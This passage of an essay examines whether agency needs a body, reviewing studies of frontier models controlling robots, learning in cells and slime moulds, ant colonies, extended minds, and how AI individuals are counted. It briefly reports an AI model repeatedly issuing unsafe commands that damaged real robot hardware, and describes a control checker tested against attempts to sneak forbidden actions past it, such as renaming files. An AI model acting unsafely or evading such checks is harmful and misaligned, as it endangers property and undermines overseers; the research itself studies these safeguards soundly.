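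Ma and Narayanan expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, and they concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. But they deny that intelligence requires such intuition, because they define intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, and a digital agent's environment contains no physical objects. Their conclusion is convincing given that definition, but someone who thinks intelligence includes coping with the physical world will object that the definition assumes the conclusion.

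### What language alone can teach

How much a system can learn about the physical world without a body is partly an empirical question. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the internal activity of language models trained only on text contains a rough map. When a model read the name of a place, a simple linear formula applied to that activity could estimate the place's latitude and longitude.

Language models do less well on what we learn through our own bodies. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing ratings from thousands of volunteers. The scales included how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience what it names by smell, and how much that thing involves the hands or feet. The models agreed with people most on nonsensory dimensions, less on sensory ones, and least on those that concern movement. Models that had also learned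 from images were closer to people on the visual dimensions.

This pattern fits Chalmers's view that thinkers without senses would have limited understanding of sensory and bodily matters, and it suggests that vision can narrow the gap without a body. But these were older models such as GPT-4, and ratings are an indirect measure, since a person who has never danced might rate "tango" exactly as a dancer does. Testing whether a model has acquired anything like physical skill requires giving it something to move.

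### GPT-6 Astra as a robot's controller

Until recently, engineers who used a language model in a robot usually let it choose what to do next and left the movements to a separate policy trained on robot data. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the separate policy and gave GPT-6 Astra direct control of a simulated two-armed robot. They kept the model's weights fixed and tested it on all 42 tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark.

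At each turn, the model receives images from cameras on the robot's head and each wrist, the positions of both hands, and the joint angles. It also receives the text of everything that has happened so far, but only the two latest sets of images. It outputs a target, such as moving the right hand to particular coordinates and opening the gripper. Ordinary software with no learned components then calculates the joint movements and carries them out. The next message gives the hand's final distance from the target. If the robot can't reach the target, for example because it is below the table, the robot stays still and the model gets an error message. The model has no ready-made command for picking something up, and it can make at most 100 decisions per attempt.

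Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 trials, or 22.48%, ahead of all 40 public robot policies on the leaderboard. The best of them, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34%. Two other general models did far worse with the same interface. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of trials, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% of a smaller set. The comparison with the robot policies wasn't quite even, because the general models also received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it.

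Astra's lead came from only some kinds of task:

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra, success (%) | DM0.5, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 |

Astra solved 40% of the trials in which the robot had to complete an equation, a task on which no public policy succeeded. It never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could pick out the tile that matched an opponent's play but failed every trial, while one robot policy succeeded in 90%. When building a tower, it sometimes knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. On these tasks, knowing what to do did not guarantee being able to do it, much as Dreyfus would have expected.

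### How much of the clumsiness is Astra's?

The interface could also cause a low score, and later work suggests that it caused a good part of this one. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept Astra and the software that moves the arms but improved the rest of the harness. They let the model keep all its images from the current attempt, and stopped each movement after at most 0.8 seconds so that the model could look again. These two changes raised its score, which includes credit for partial success, from 29.7 to 38.0 out of 100 on 111 trials covering every task. They then added gripper readings, depth estimates calculated from the images, and a tool for computing 3D positions. With these additions and no limit on the number of decisions, the score reached 50.3.

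On precision tasks, the final system scored 29.1, compared with 12.7 for the original harness in the full evaluation. Depth images were especially helpful. In 42 trials, giving them to the model reduced the number of times a gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16. So some of what looked like missing bodily skill was a lack of information about distance. Many of the remaining failures came from slipping grasps, accidental knocks and plans that didn't suit the arm.

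The results were very different on a second benchmark, RoboMME, which consists of 16 simulated tasks that depend on remembering something, such as which container hides a cube after the containers have changed places. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, gave Astra closely spaced images from the whole episode and let it choose each position of the hand. It succeeded in 737 of 800 trials (92.1%), while the best policy on the leaderboard had reached 60.8%. Human players scored 90.5%, but they only chose skills from a list, and a planner with full knowledge of the scene carried them out.

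Only 63 trials failed, and 46 of those came from two tasks. In one, the robot had to move a cube the way a video showed. Astra succeeded all 21 times when it had to pick the cube up, but only 6 times out of 29 when it had to push it. In all 23 failures, it had described the right kind of push but declared the job finished with the gripper still closed, which the benchmark doesn't accept. In the other task, it had to press a button when a moving cube reached a target. It touched the button by accident in 12 trials and pressed too late in 11.

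The gap between 92.1% and 22.48% doesn't measure how much memory helps, because the tasks and interfaces differ. The RoboMME figure may also be slightly too high. In an earlier full run, Astra failed all 50 trials of one task because the camera faced the robot and showed left and right reversed. Jedlicki and colleagues then added a sentence about this to the instructions, and Astra succeeded in 49 of the 50, which raised the overall score by about six percentage points. A person at the controls would probably have moved the arm once, seen it go the wrong way and adjusted.

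### Learning from demonstrations and from mistakes

Astra, a model that has never had a body, succeeded less often when it was shown an example of the task. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 340 RoboDojo trials, with and without a demonstration of one successful attempt at the same task with the objects arranged differently. It succeeded in 22.9% of trials without the demonstration, 17.9% with images and hand positions from it, and 12.9% with a written account of it. The images and hand positions turned 31 failures into successes but 48 successes into failures. The model may have copied positions that suited the other arrangement, or it may have already known what to do and needed better control, which the example didn't provide.

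Demonstrations do help in some settings. They produced large gains for RoboICL on a real robot arm. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, also found a benefit on five simulated tasks with ten trials each. Success rose from 64% without an example to 86% when the model received images, a written description and the recorded movements, but fell to 46% when it received only the first and last images. The benefit of a demonstration evidently depends on the task and on how much the demonstration reveals about the movements.

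Zhang and colleagues also changed the relation between Astra's commands and what it saw, in eight arrangements where it could normally pick up the object. With every image upside down, it succeeded in all eight. When they reversed the coordinates, it succeeded in four. In one of these, it noticed after four commands that the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table, concluded that it had confused forward and backward, and corrected itself. When every movement missed by about 10 centimetres in a random direction, it succeeded in three.

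In sensorimotor terms, the model was working out an unfamiliar set of contingencies, at least in the case it described. The evidence is thin, because each condition had only eight trials and the reversed limits in the instructions may have revealed the change. Still, a system that has already learned a great deal may be able to acquire within a few minutes some of what embodied theories attribute to long practice with one body.

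### Slow decisions

Astra can adjust to a body but can't yet control one in real time. Each decision in the RoboMME tests took 18.3 seconds on average, and the simulator paused while the model worked. In one recorded trial of the button task, the cube reached its target after about 2 seconds and again after about 6. If the simulator had kept running, the cube would have reached the target at least four more times during a single decision.

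The problem is worse for walking. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra needed 250 decisions to produce 30 seconds of movement. Each decision took about 40 seconds, whereas a person who trips has well under a second to react. The computation took nearly three hours in total, and none of Astra's five attempts at the obstacle course reached the goal.

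A model can get around this by writing a program instead of choosing every movement. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, Astra wrote code that sent commands 20 times per second to two simulated hands at a piano. After 32 practice attempts, the program scored 0.90 out of 1 for hitting the right notes in a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", slightly above a controller trained by reinforcement learning. When the researchers moved the tune up two semitones without letting Astra revise the code, the score fell to 0.68. The program had a skill of sorts, but it transferred to a new key much less well than a pianist's would.

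The alternative is to combine a general model with a policy that has learned from robots. Experience with robot bodies helps most where contact and coordination are difficult. The Galbot Team let Astra check and correct the movements proposed by π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the pair succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 26% for Astra alone, and π0.5 supplied 86% of the movement. With dexterous hands that have separate fingers, Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100, π0.5 scored 44.2 and the pair scored 61.6. But on ten simpler tasks with one arm, Astra alone succeeded in 98% of trials, compared with 92% for the pair.

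### Other models and real robots

Astra isn't unique. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, gave four general models the same harness on a benchmark called RoboColiseum. The table compares them with Paimon, the highest-scoring policy on its leaderboard:

| | Overall | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
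| Paimon (robot policy) | 77.5 | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.3 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.0 | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.9 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.9 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 |

Four models from three companies follow instructions very well but trail the listed robot policies on general manipulation, such as pouring, scooping and coordinating two arms. All four failed every attempt to stack bowls, mostly because they couldn't grip the rim. Gemini ran with less reasoning per decision than the others, so its scores may understate what it can do. Because models from all three companies share this weakness, it is less likely to come from one company's training, although all four also used the same harness.

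Mistakes have worse consequences on real robots. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. One of the 33 trials they kept succeeded completely, but these trials are a selected sample, so they don't give a success rate. Zhou and colleagues report 40% success on their own real-robot tasks without demonstrations. Astra reliably picked things up and put them down, but failed entirely at some tasks that required careful alignment. They also designed simulated tasks that are easy to understand but require exact angles and combined turning and sliding, and Astra succeeded in 11.1% of them.

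### Whose experience did the model use?

In every one of these tests the model had a body to control, so none of them shows an agent acting without one. They do show that an individual doesn't need a long personal history in a body for simple manipulation. Astra, whose weights are fixed, can pick up scissors with an arm it has never used, and it often does so better than policies trained specifically on robots. For precise contact, the evidence still favours systems that have learned from robot data. Better harnesses have already reduced the gap, but nobody knows how far they can reduce it.

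We can't conclude that Astra's skill came from language and pictures alone. Jedlicki and colleagues point out that its training data are unknown. Those data may include recordings of robots, simulations or even material about these benchmarks. GPT-5.5 did about 25 times worse with the same interface, so something about the newer model matters a great deal, but we can't tell from the tests whether it is robot data, better vision or better reasoning.

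Even without robot data, the model would have learned from bodies, because people with hands wrote the instructions for opening jars and filmed each other doing it. Tom Froese, an enactivist, has proposed that language models therefore have a technologically mediated embodiment and aren't simply disembodied. On one reading, recordings carry the results of human sensing and acting into the network, and its users and tools connect its outputs back to the world.

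This is a useful correction to the idea that such models learned from nothing but symbols, but it stretches the word "embodiment". A library also contains the results of human experience, and we don't say that it has a body. If other people's bodies are enough, the claim that an agent needs a body is no longer about the agent itself but about where its knowledge came from.

A model that learns from other agents' recordings is a little like the kittens that rode in Held and Hein's gondola, and its poor precision may come from learning more by watching than by acting. But a better harness improved Astra's precision without any change to its weights. A developer could test whether a model needs data from robots by training one version with robot recordings and one without, then giving both the same arm and harness. This wouldn't show whether a model could learn to use an arm without data from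 any body, because the second version's training data would still show people using their bodies.

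## Can an agent be smaller or larger than one network in one body?

A general model such as Astra can run many robots at once, so counting networks and counting bodies can give different numbers of agents. A rat has one network and one body, which is part of why that pairing looks like the natural unit for an agent. But a rat's billions of cells also respond to their surroundings, and ant colonies seem to choose and act as a whole.

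### Agents inside agents

The biologist Michael Levin argues in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) that an animal is many agents at once. He defines an individual by the scale of the goals it can pursue. A goal here, as in control engineering, is a state that a system works to reach and returns to after a disturbance. An individual's "cognitive light cone" extends to the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and try to affect. A tick's cone is tiny, because it senses only what is next to it and remembers very little. A dog remembers a lot, but it can't care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. People plan decades ahead, and sometimes for the whole planet.

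The light cones of several individuals can overlap in one body. A cell keeps its own chemistry within bounds, while a group of cells can regulate something much larger, such as the shape of a face. When experimenters put a tadpole's eyes and jaws in the wrong places, the organs moved along unusual paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog's face. A tail grafted onto a salamander's flank slowly turned into a limb. The length of a limb is not a property of any single cell, so Levin attributes the goal of reaching that length to the group.

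Levin explains cancer in the same way. Healthy cells exchange electrical signals with their neighbours and help to maintain organs that outlast them. A cancer cell has lost this contact, so it works only for itself and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. In his view, its self has shrunk from a whole body to one cell, though it is no more selfish than before. He infers that changing the electrical signals alone should be able to cause or prevent tumours, and cites supporting experiments on tadpoles. Altering the voltage of one group of cells made pigment cells spread like a cancer in animals with normal genes. The opposite change stopped human cancer genes from causing their usual tumours.

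These results are good evidence that cells need signals from one another to maintain a body. They are weaker evidence that cells have selves, because a biologist could accept every experiment and say only that the signals restrain growth. Levin judges such descriptions by whether they improve prediction and control, and the tadpole results support his description by that standard. But a thermostat also acts to reach a set state, so it has a very small light cone. Levin accepts this because he wants a scale for comparing individuals, not a sharp line. His account therefore doesn't show that a cell or an organ is an agent in any stronger sense than a thermostat is.

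### Learning without neurons

The case for small agents would be stronger if some of them could learn. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond creature, seemed to learn. As Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025) recounts, he repeatedly squirted an irritating dye at it. The creature first bent away, then used its hair-like cilia to spit water at the pipette, and finally contracted into the holdfast that anchored it. When it came out half a minute later and met the dye again, it contracted at once. A team using the right species reproduced this in 2019. Biologists had long thought that nobody could, but the main earlier attempt had used a different species.

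A much larger experiment tested habituation, in which an organism responds less and less to a repeated, irrelevant stimulus. *Habituation in non-neural organisms* (Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour, 2016) studied the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several square metres. Once a day, each of 410 slime moulds had to cross a 13-millimetre bridge of gel to reach food. For five days, 140 crossed bridges containing quinine and 70 crossed bridges containing caffeine, both of which slime moulds avoid. The other 200 crossed plain bridges.

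On the first day, slime moulds with plain bridges took about an hour to enter the bridge and another hour to cross it. Those with quinine took two and a half hours to enter and four hours to cross. By the end of five days, the quinine group crossed about twice as fast as it had on the first day. On the sixth day, Boisseau and colleagues swapped quinine and caffeine for some slime moulds. Those used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those used to caffeine still avoided quinine, so they hadn't simply become tired or insensitive to chemicals in general. After two days of plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as much as it had at first, while the caffeine group had only partly recovered its aversion.

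A slime mould may remember a substance by storing it. According to CNRS News' *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them*, slime moulds trained with salt contained ten times as much salt as untrained ones. In neutral surroundings, the trained ones lost both the salt and the habituation within two days. Injecting salt into untrained slime moulds changed their behaviour within two hours. Salt flowing between slime moulds could also explain a result in Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?*. Researchers fused trained and untrained slime moulds for three hours, then separated them, and both parts tolerated salt. But the stored chemical may not be the whole mechanism. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* found that training with quinine also changed the slime mould's network of internal tubes from a branching tree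 to a mesh.

Cells from a human body can also keep a record of what has happened to them. People remember a list better if they spread their study over several sessions. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in cells grown in a dish. They used chemicals that switch on signals involved in memory in neurons, and engineered the cells to make a glowing protein whenever a stretch of DNA that takes part in memory was active.

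Four three-minute pulses, ten minutes apart, produced a stronger glow a day later than one twelve-minute pulse did. With one of the chemicals, the glow after 24 hours was 29% above that of untreated cells following a single three-minute pulse, and 391% above following four spaced pulses. Two pulses spread over the same period had no lasting effect, so the number of repetitions mattered as well as the total time. These figures come from a cell line derived from a tumour of immature nerve cells, so the term "non-neural" is slightly loose, but Kukushkin and colleagues also found the effect in a second line, from a kidney.

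Even the chemistry inside a cell may be able to learn. Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, took 35 published computer models of networks in which genes, proteins or other molecules raise and lower one another's levels. They gave three members of a network the parts of food, bell and saliva in Pavlov's experiments with dogs. A network of n members allows

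n(n − 1)(n − 2)

ways of doing this, which is 6 for three members and 720 for ten. In one of their five tests, they stimulated "food" and "bell" together and then checked whether "bell" alone had begun to affect "saliva". They found some kind of memory in 31 of the 35 models, and three of the other four had fewer than four members. Random networks didn't behave in this way. The connections never changed during training, so these networks learn much as Blynel's robot did, by settling into a different stable pattern of activity. Whether real cells make use of this ability is a further question.

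### Memory without agency

One could reply that these experiments show adaptation or memory, which is a long way from agency. The neuroscientist Sam Gershman told Quanta Magazine that even a footprint is a memory, and nobody thinks wet sand is an agent. In the same article, Nikolay Kukushkin argues that it is arbitrary to require a memory to show up in behaviour. Neurons removed from a trained sea slug still carry the trace of the training, although there is no longer a body to flinch. He seems right about memory, but if memory can exist in something that can't act, finding a memory is weak evidence that its owner is an agent.

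The kidney cells, for example, only glowed in the experiment, and their glowing had no effect on the pulses they received, so there was no loop between acting and sensing. The models of gene networks have the same limitation, since the researchers chose every stimulus in advance.

The slime mould is different because it crawls toward food and hesitates at a repellent, so it meets the general definition of an agent before it has learned anything. Habituation makes it slightly more flexible, but a response that fades isn't a new way of reaching a goal. The dispute over whether to call habituation learning is mostly about definitions. One cognitive scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine compares it to the debate over whether Pluto is a planet.

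Some agents are much smaller than an animal with a brain, and some of these probably live inside animals. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium, for example, senses its target, steers toward it and maintains its own membrane. The evidence for agency is much weaker for the chemical networks inside the cell, which have no obvious surroundings to act on.

### Neurons that played Pong

A dish of neurons has the kind of network that the usual picture of an agent requires, though it isn't an organism. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connects neurons grown on electrode-covered chips to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The neurons came from mouse embryos and human stem cells. Each chip started with about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, an article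 on the ethics of the project.

Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief, regular stimulation. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction. The free energy principle implies that neurons should come to avoid unpredictable input, and here they could avoid it only by hitting the ball.

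Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15 in 399 sessions. The controls included chips without cells, a paddle driven by random noise, and cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. Only the cultures that played normally improved, and in the later period they had longer rallies than all these controls. In a further 486 sessions, cultures didn't improve if silence replaced the feedback on what the paddle did, or if the ball bounced back after a miss and the game went on, even though they still received information about the ball's position.

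The 239 sessions of normal play in the first experiment came from only 20 cultures, so they are weaker evidence than 239 independent sessions would be. The human neurons also started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement only brought them up to the chips' level. Performance didn't rise significantly over three days of testing, so there is little reason to think the cultures kept what they had learned.

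Most of the controversy was about the word "sentience". Kagan and colleagues apply it to anything "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. But most people take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment didn't test. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter by thirty scientists, describes a widespread negative reaction among researchers. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called what the cultures did "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The NESS (2022), a sceptics' blog, objected that Pong was only a metaphor, since someone could have displayed the same signals as a different game.

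The objection to "sentience" seems right. The objection to "Pong" matters less, because the culture's output changed its input regardless of what the screen showed. DishBrain had a neural network, a simulated body and a loop between them, and it learned for at least 20 minutes. A bacterium seems a clearer case of an agent, even though it does worse on those criteria, because it gets the food it needs by swimming, whereas DishBrain's neurons received nutrients regardless of how well the culture played.

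Avoiding unpredictable input could be described as the culture's own goal. A simpler explanation is that irregular stimulation may disrupt whatever pattern of activity produced the miss, until the culture happens on a pattern that produces hits and the disruption stops. The experiment doesn't clearly favour either description.

### Colonies that choose

Groups of animals can also do things that no member does alone. When a colony of rock ants needs a new nest, scouts inspect possible sites and recruit others to the ones they like, and the colony moves once enough ants have gathered at one site. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported in 2012 that colonies chose better than single ants when there were many sites. A lone ant had to visit many sites herself, while each ant in a colony visited only a few, so the colony compared more sites than any one of its members did.

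Harvester ant workers live for about a year, but their colony may live for decades. Deborah Gordon found that older colonies respond more consistently to disturbances than younger ones, although their workers are no older. This may reflect colony size more than learning, so it is only weak evidence that a group can learn during its lifetime.

The nest choice is better evidence of agency. The colony senses through its scouts and acts by moving, and some choices are better for it than others. A colony that has split between two sites will usually reunite, whereas a crowd that splits up among a stadium's exits doesn't try to stay together. The ants can still be agents if the colony is one, just as a white blood cell can be an agent inside an animal that is also an agent.

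### A notebook as part of an agent

Some philosophers think that a person's tools can become part of them. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, consulting it easily and trusting what it says, so it wouldn't apply to a book in a distant library.

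These requirements work better than requiring only coupling, which would include far too much. They also apply well to a robot whose harness keeps its experience in files. If the notebook is part of Otto, there is a good case that the files are part of the robot, even if they are stored on a computer elsewhere.

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) finds that whether a person and a tool can together be an agent depends on the test. The person meets the philosopher Donald Davidson's test, which requires beliefs, intentions and a grasp of language, but the combination doesn't. Tomczyk prefers Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity, and argues that the whole system can meet them. The person and the tool form a unit to achieve something the person couldn't achieve alone, and the activity and its purpose come from inside that unit. She accepts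 that the person is responsible for this, but doesn't think it matters where in the system the initiative comes from.

It does seem to matter, though. A woman in a hat also starts her own actions and pursues her own values, so by the same reasoning the woman and the hat would together be an agent. Tomczyk could reply that the hat contributes nothing to the task. But then the task determines what belongs to the agent, and an observer can choose the task. Tomczyk partly accepts this, citing Fred Cummins's remark about a kitten whose mother moves it to keep it warm. If we count mother and kitten as one system, the movement comes from inside it, and the family becomes an agent.

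### Committees and companies

Organisations are harder to dismiss, because their decisions can differ from those of their members. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an argument of this kind from a puzzle about voting. Suppose that three directors have agreed to buy a robot only if it is both safe and affordable:

| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
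| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each director's view is consistent. To be consistent, the board needs a rule, such as voting on the reasons and accepting whatever follows. The board would then buy the robot although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. To predict what the board will do, we have to know what it has accepted as a board, which is some reason to say that it has beliefs and intentions of its own. This example suggests that an intention-based test less strict than Davidson's might recognise agents that aren't individual people, although Tomczyk thinks that only the enactive test can.

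The enactive test raises a different problem for groups. Tomczyk reports John Mingers's objection that an organisation doesn't produce its members the way a cell produces its parts. People come from elsewhere, can leave when they like and may belong to several organisations at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that the parts of a social system are communications rather than people, and that communications produce further communications. Mingers replied that this doesn't explain how communications arise from what people do.

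Mingers's objection is weaker than it looks, because a cell doesn't make its own atoms either. It takes them in and gives them a place in its organisation, much as a company turns people into accountants and drivers. A company also earns the money that pays them, and it collapses if it stops earning. By this standard it is a better candidate for agency than a walking robot, which does nothing to replace its own parts. However, a company lacks a clear boundary, since an employee who goes home stops being part of its activity but still exists.

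### One network in many robots

An animal's brain and body stay together, but a developer can run one network in many bodies, replace the network in one body, move it to another or copy it. Jan Kulveit discussed what this means for individuality in "The Pando Problem" (2025), named after a grove of aspens in Utah with about 47,000 stems and a single root system. Whether Pando is one tree or many depends on why we are asking. Kulveit argues that people apply to AI an idea of the individual that comes from humans, for whom it is almost always obvious what counts as one person. Someone who says that an AI wants to preserve its goals might mean a single conversation, the character that appears in many conversations or the weights that produce them all.

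The table shows how the count of individuals changes with the standard for being the same one:

| Case | By weights | By body | By memory | By continuous history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network runs 100 robots, each with its own files | one | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A robot keeps its files but gets a new network | a new one | the same one | the same one | disputed |
| A network and its files move to a new body | the same one | a new one | the same one | disputed |
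| Two copies in two bodies learn different things | one, until the weights change | two | two | two with a shared past |

Suppose a hospital has 100 delivery robots, all controlled by one network in a data centre. The computer might process all 100 camera images together to save time, but still calculate each robot's command only from that robot's own image and files. The robots would then share a network without being one agent. If the network instead combines all the images and chooses all the commands together, a spill in robot 7's image can make robot 12 turn round. That system is much more like a single agent with 100 bodies. The weights could be the same in both designs, so we can't use them to determine how many agents there are.

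Weights are also a poor standard because, if a robot's exact weights made it the individual it is, every update would create a new individual. A robot with frozen weights could last for years, while one that learned by changing its weights would last only until the next update. That is an odd result for anyone who thinks lifetime learning is central to agency.

Replacing the network can change a robot's behavior a great deal. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra controlled the same simulated arms far better than GPT-5.5 did. A hospital robot upgraded this way overnight would still have its notes about which patients sleep in the afternoon, but it would handle a tray quite differently. Nurses who care about the notes might call it the same robot, while an engineer investigating a dropped tray would need to know which network was running.

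Moving the network to another body causes the opposite problem. Suppose the old robot's left wheel was stiff, and the network had learned to steer slightly to the right to compensate. In a robot with good wheels, the same habit would make it drift into the wall. The new robot would remember the route but would have to learn again how to drive it, because some of what the network had learned was about its old body and would no longer be useful.

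Memory or history can't fully define a robot's identity if the robot can be copied. Suppose robots A and B both copy robot O's network and files, and O is then switched off. If A and B are both O, they must be the same robot. But they may be on different floors, learning different things. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed similar cases for people and concluded that what matters is whether someone continues the original's memories and character, which two people could do at once. This seems the best answer for robots too. Once we know what A and B inherited and how they differ now, there may be nothing more to discover about which one is "really" O.

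Merging copies of a robot is harder than making them. Suppose a weight w controls how the robot corrects its steering, and starts at 0 in copies A and B. A learns w = 1 on a floor where the corridors slope one way, and B learns w = −1 on a floor where they slope the other way. If an engineer merges the two by averaging their weights, the result is w = 0, and the merged robot has neither correction. If A and B had written notes about each floor, the engineer could have kept both sets.

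### Identity by contract

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, propose a practical way for an operator to tell whether such a robot is still the individual that somebody authorised, even after it has learned new skills or received a new network. They would attach its identity to a contract that states what the robot is for, what it may not do, which bodies it may use and who may update it. A short code calculated from the contract would serve as the robot's public identity.

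The robot can learn freely and become more capable within the contract, and the system logs what the robot learns without changing the code. If the robot needs more authority, a different body or a different supplier's network, the operator has to sign a change, which goes on a public record. A separate program checks the effect of each action before allowing it.

Qin and colleagues tested the checking program in software with 32 attempts to get forbidden actions past it, such as by renaming a file. A version that checked only the names of actions let through 24 of them. Two versions that examined the text of commands or the files they named let through 16 and 8, and one that traced what each action touched let through none. The last result is encouraging for a small, structured set of actions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable check for everything a robot might do,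 and that a perfect one is impossible for arbitrary programs.

They also tested two ways of doing without the contract. When they taught small language models a specific rule, the models mostly became more cautious in general. When they tried to identify models by their behaviour, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24 questions, so an operator using that test wouldn't notice if a supplier swapped one for the other. A longer test might separate these two, but any fixed list of questions can miss differences it doesn't cover.

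The proposal is a sensible way to establish who authorised what, but it has some strange consequences as an account of what an individual is. Two robots with word-for-word identical contracts would have the same code, so something else, such as their separate logs, would be needed to tell them apart. And if the operator signed for each change, a robot could receive a new network, new memories and a new body and still officially be the same individual. Qin and colleagues accept this and compare it to the ship of Theseus, which keeps its name while its planks are replaced one by one. Like a company's registration number, this kind of identity is useful to everyone who deals with the individual but doesn't hold it together. An enactivist would add that the operator supplies the robot's individuality, whereas a bacterium makes its own. Qin and colleagues have also not yet followed a single robot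 through a whole working life under such a contract.

### What organisms have in their favour

A rat's network, body, memory and history all identify the same individual, so nobody has to choose which one defines the agent. This is partly because nobody can yet copy a rat's brain. Organisms also have three features that make them good units for explaining behaviour.

An animal's parts usually survive or die together. If a rat dies, nearly all its cells die with it, so a cell usually gains nothing by working against the rest. Cancer is the exception, though even a tumour normally dies with its host. The robots in a fleet are much less consistently bound to one another's survival. One robot can fall down the stairs without harming the others, but a bad update can disable all of them in a minute.

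An organism also has only one body. A rat at a junction can't go both left and right, so its conflicting tendencies have to produce a single movement. A network with 100 robots can send 50 each way without choosing between them. Having one body is therefore a reason for the parts of a controller to work together, and it may explain some of the unity we associate with agents. There are other possible reasons. A board with one budget also has to settle its disagreements, and so does an ant colony that wouldn't survive a split.

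The remaining feature is a single stream of experience. What a rat does affects what it senses next, and what it learns affects what it does later. If a company pools the data from its robots, one robot's mistakes may improve another robot while the first is scrapped. The fleet has learned, but the robot that made the mistakes hasn't. Lifetime learning in the usual sense requires an individual's behaviour to change because of its own experience.

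Engineers could give a robot all three features by keeping its weights on board, never copying them and never updating it from outside. They have little reason to, since copying and pooling make robots easier to improve. Living things don't always have these features either. A researcher can cut a slime mould into pieces, train half of them and fuse them again, and it is hard to say how many individuals took part in the experiment.
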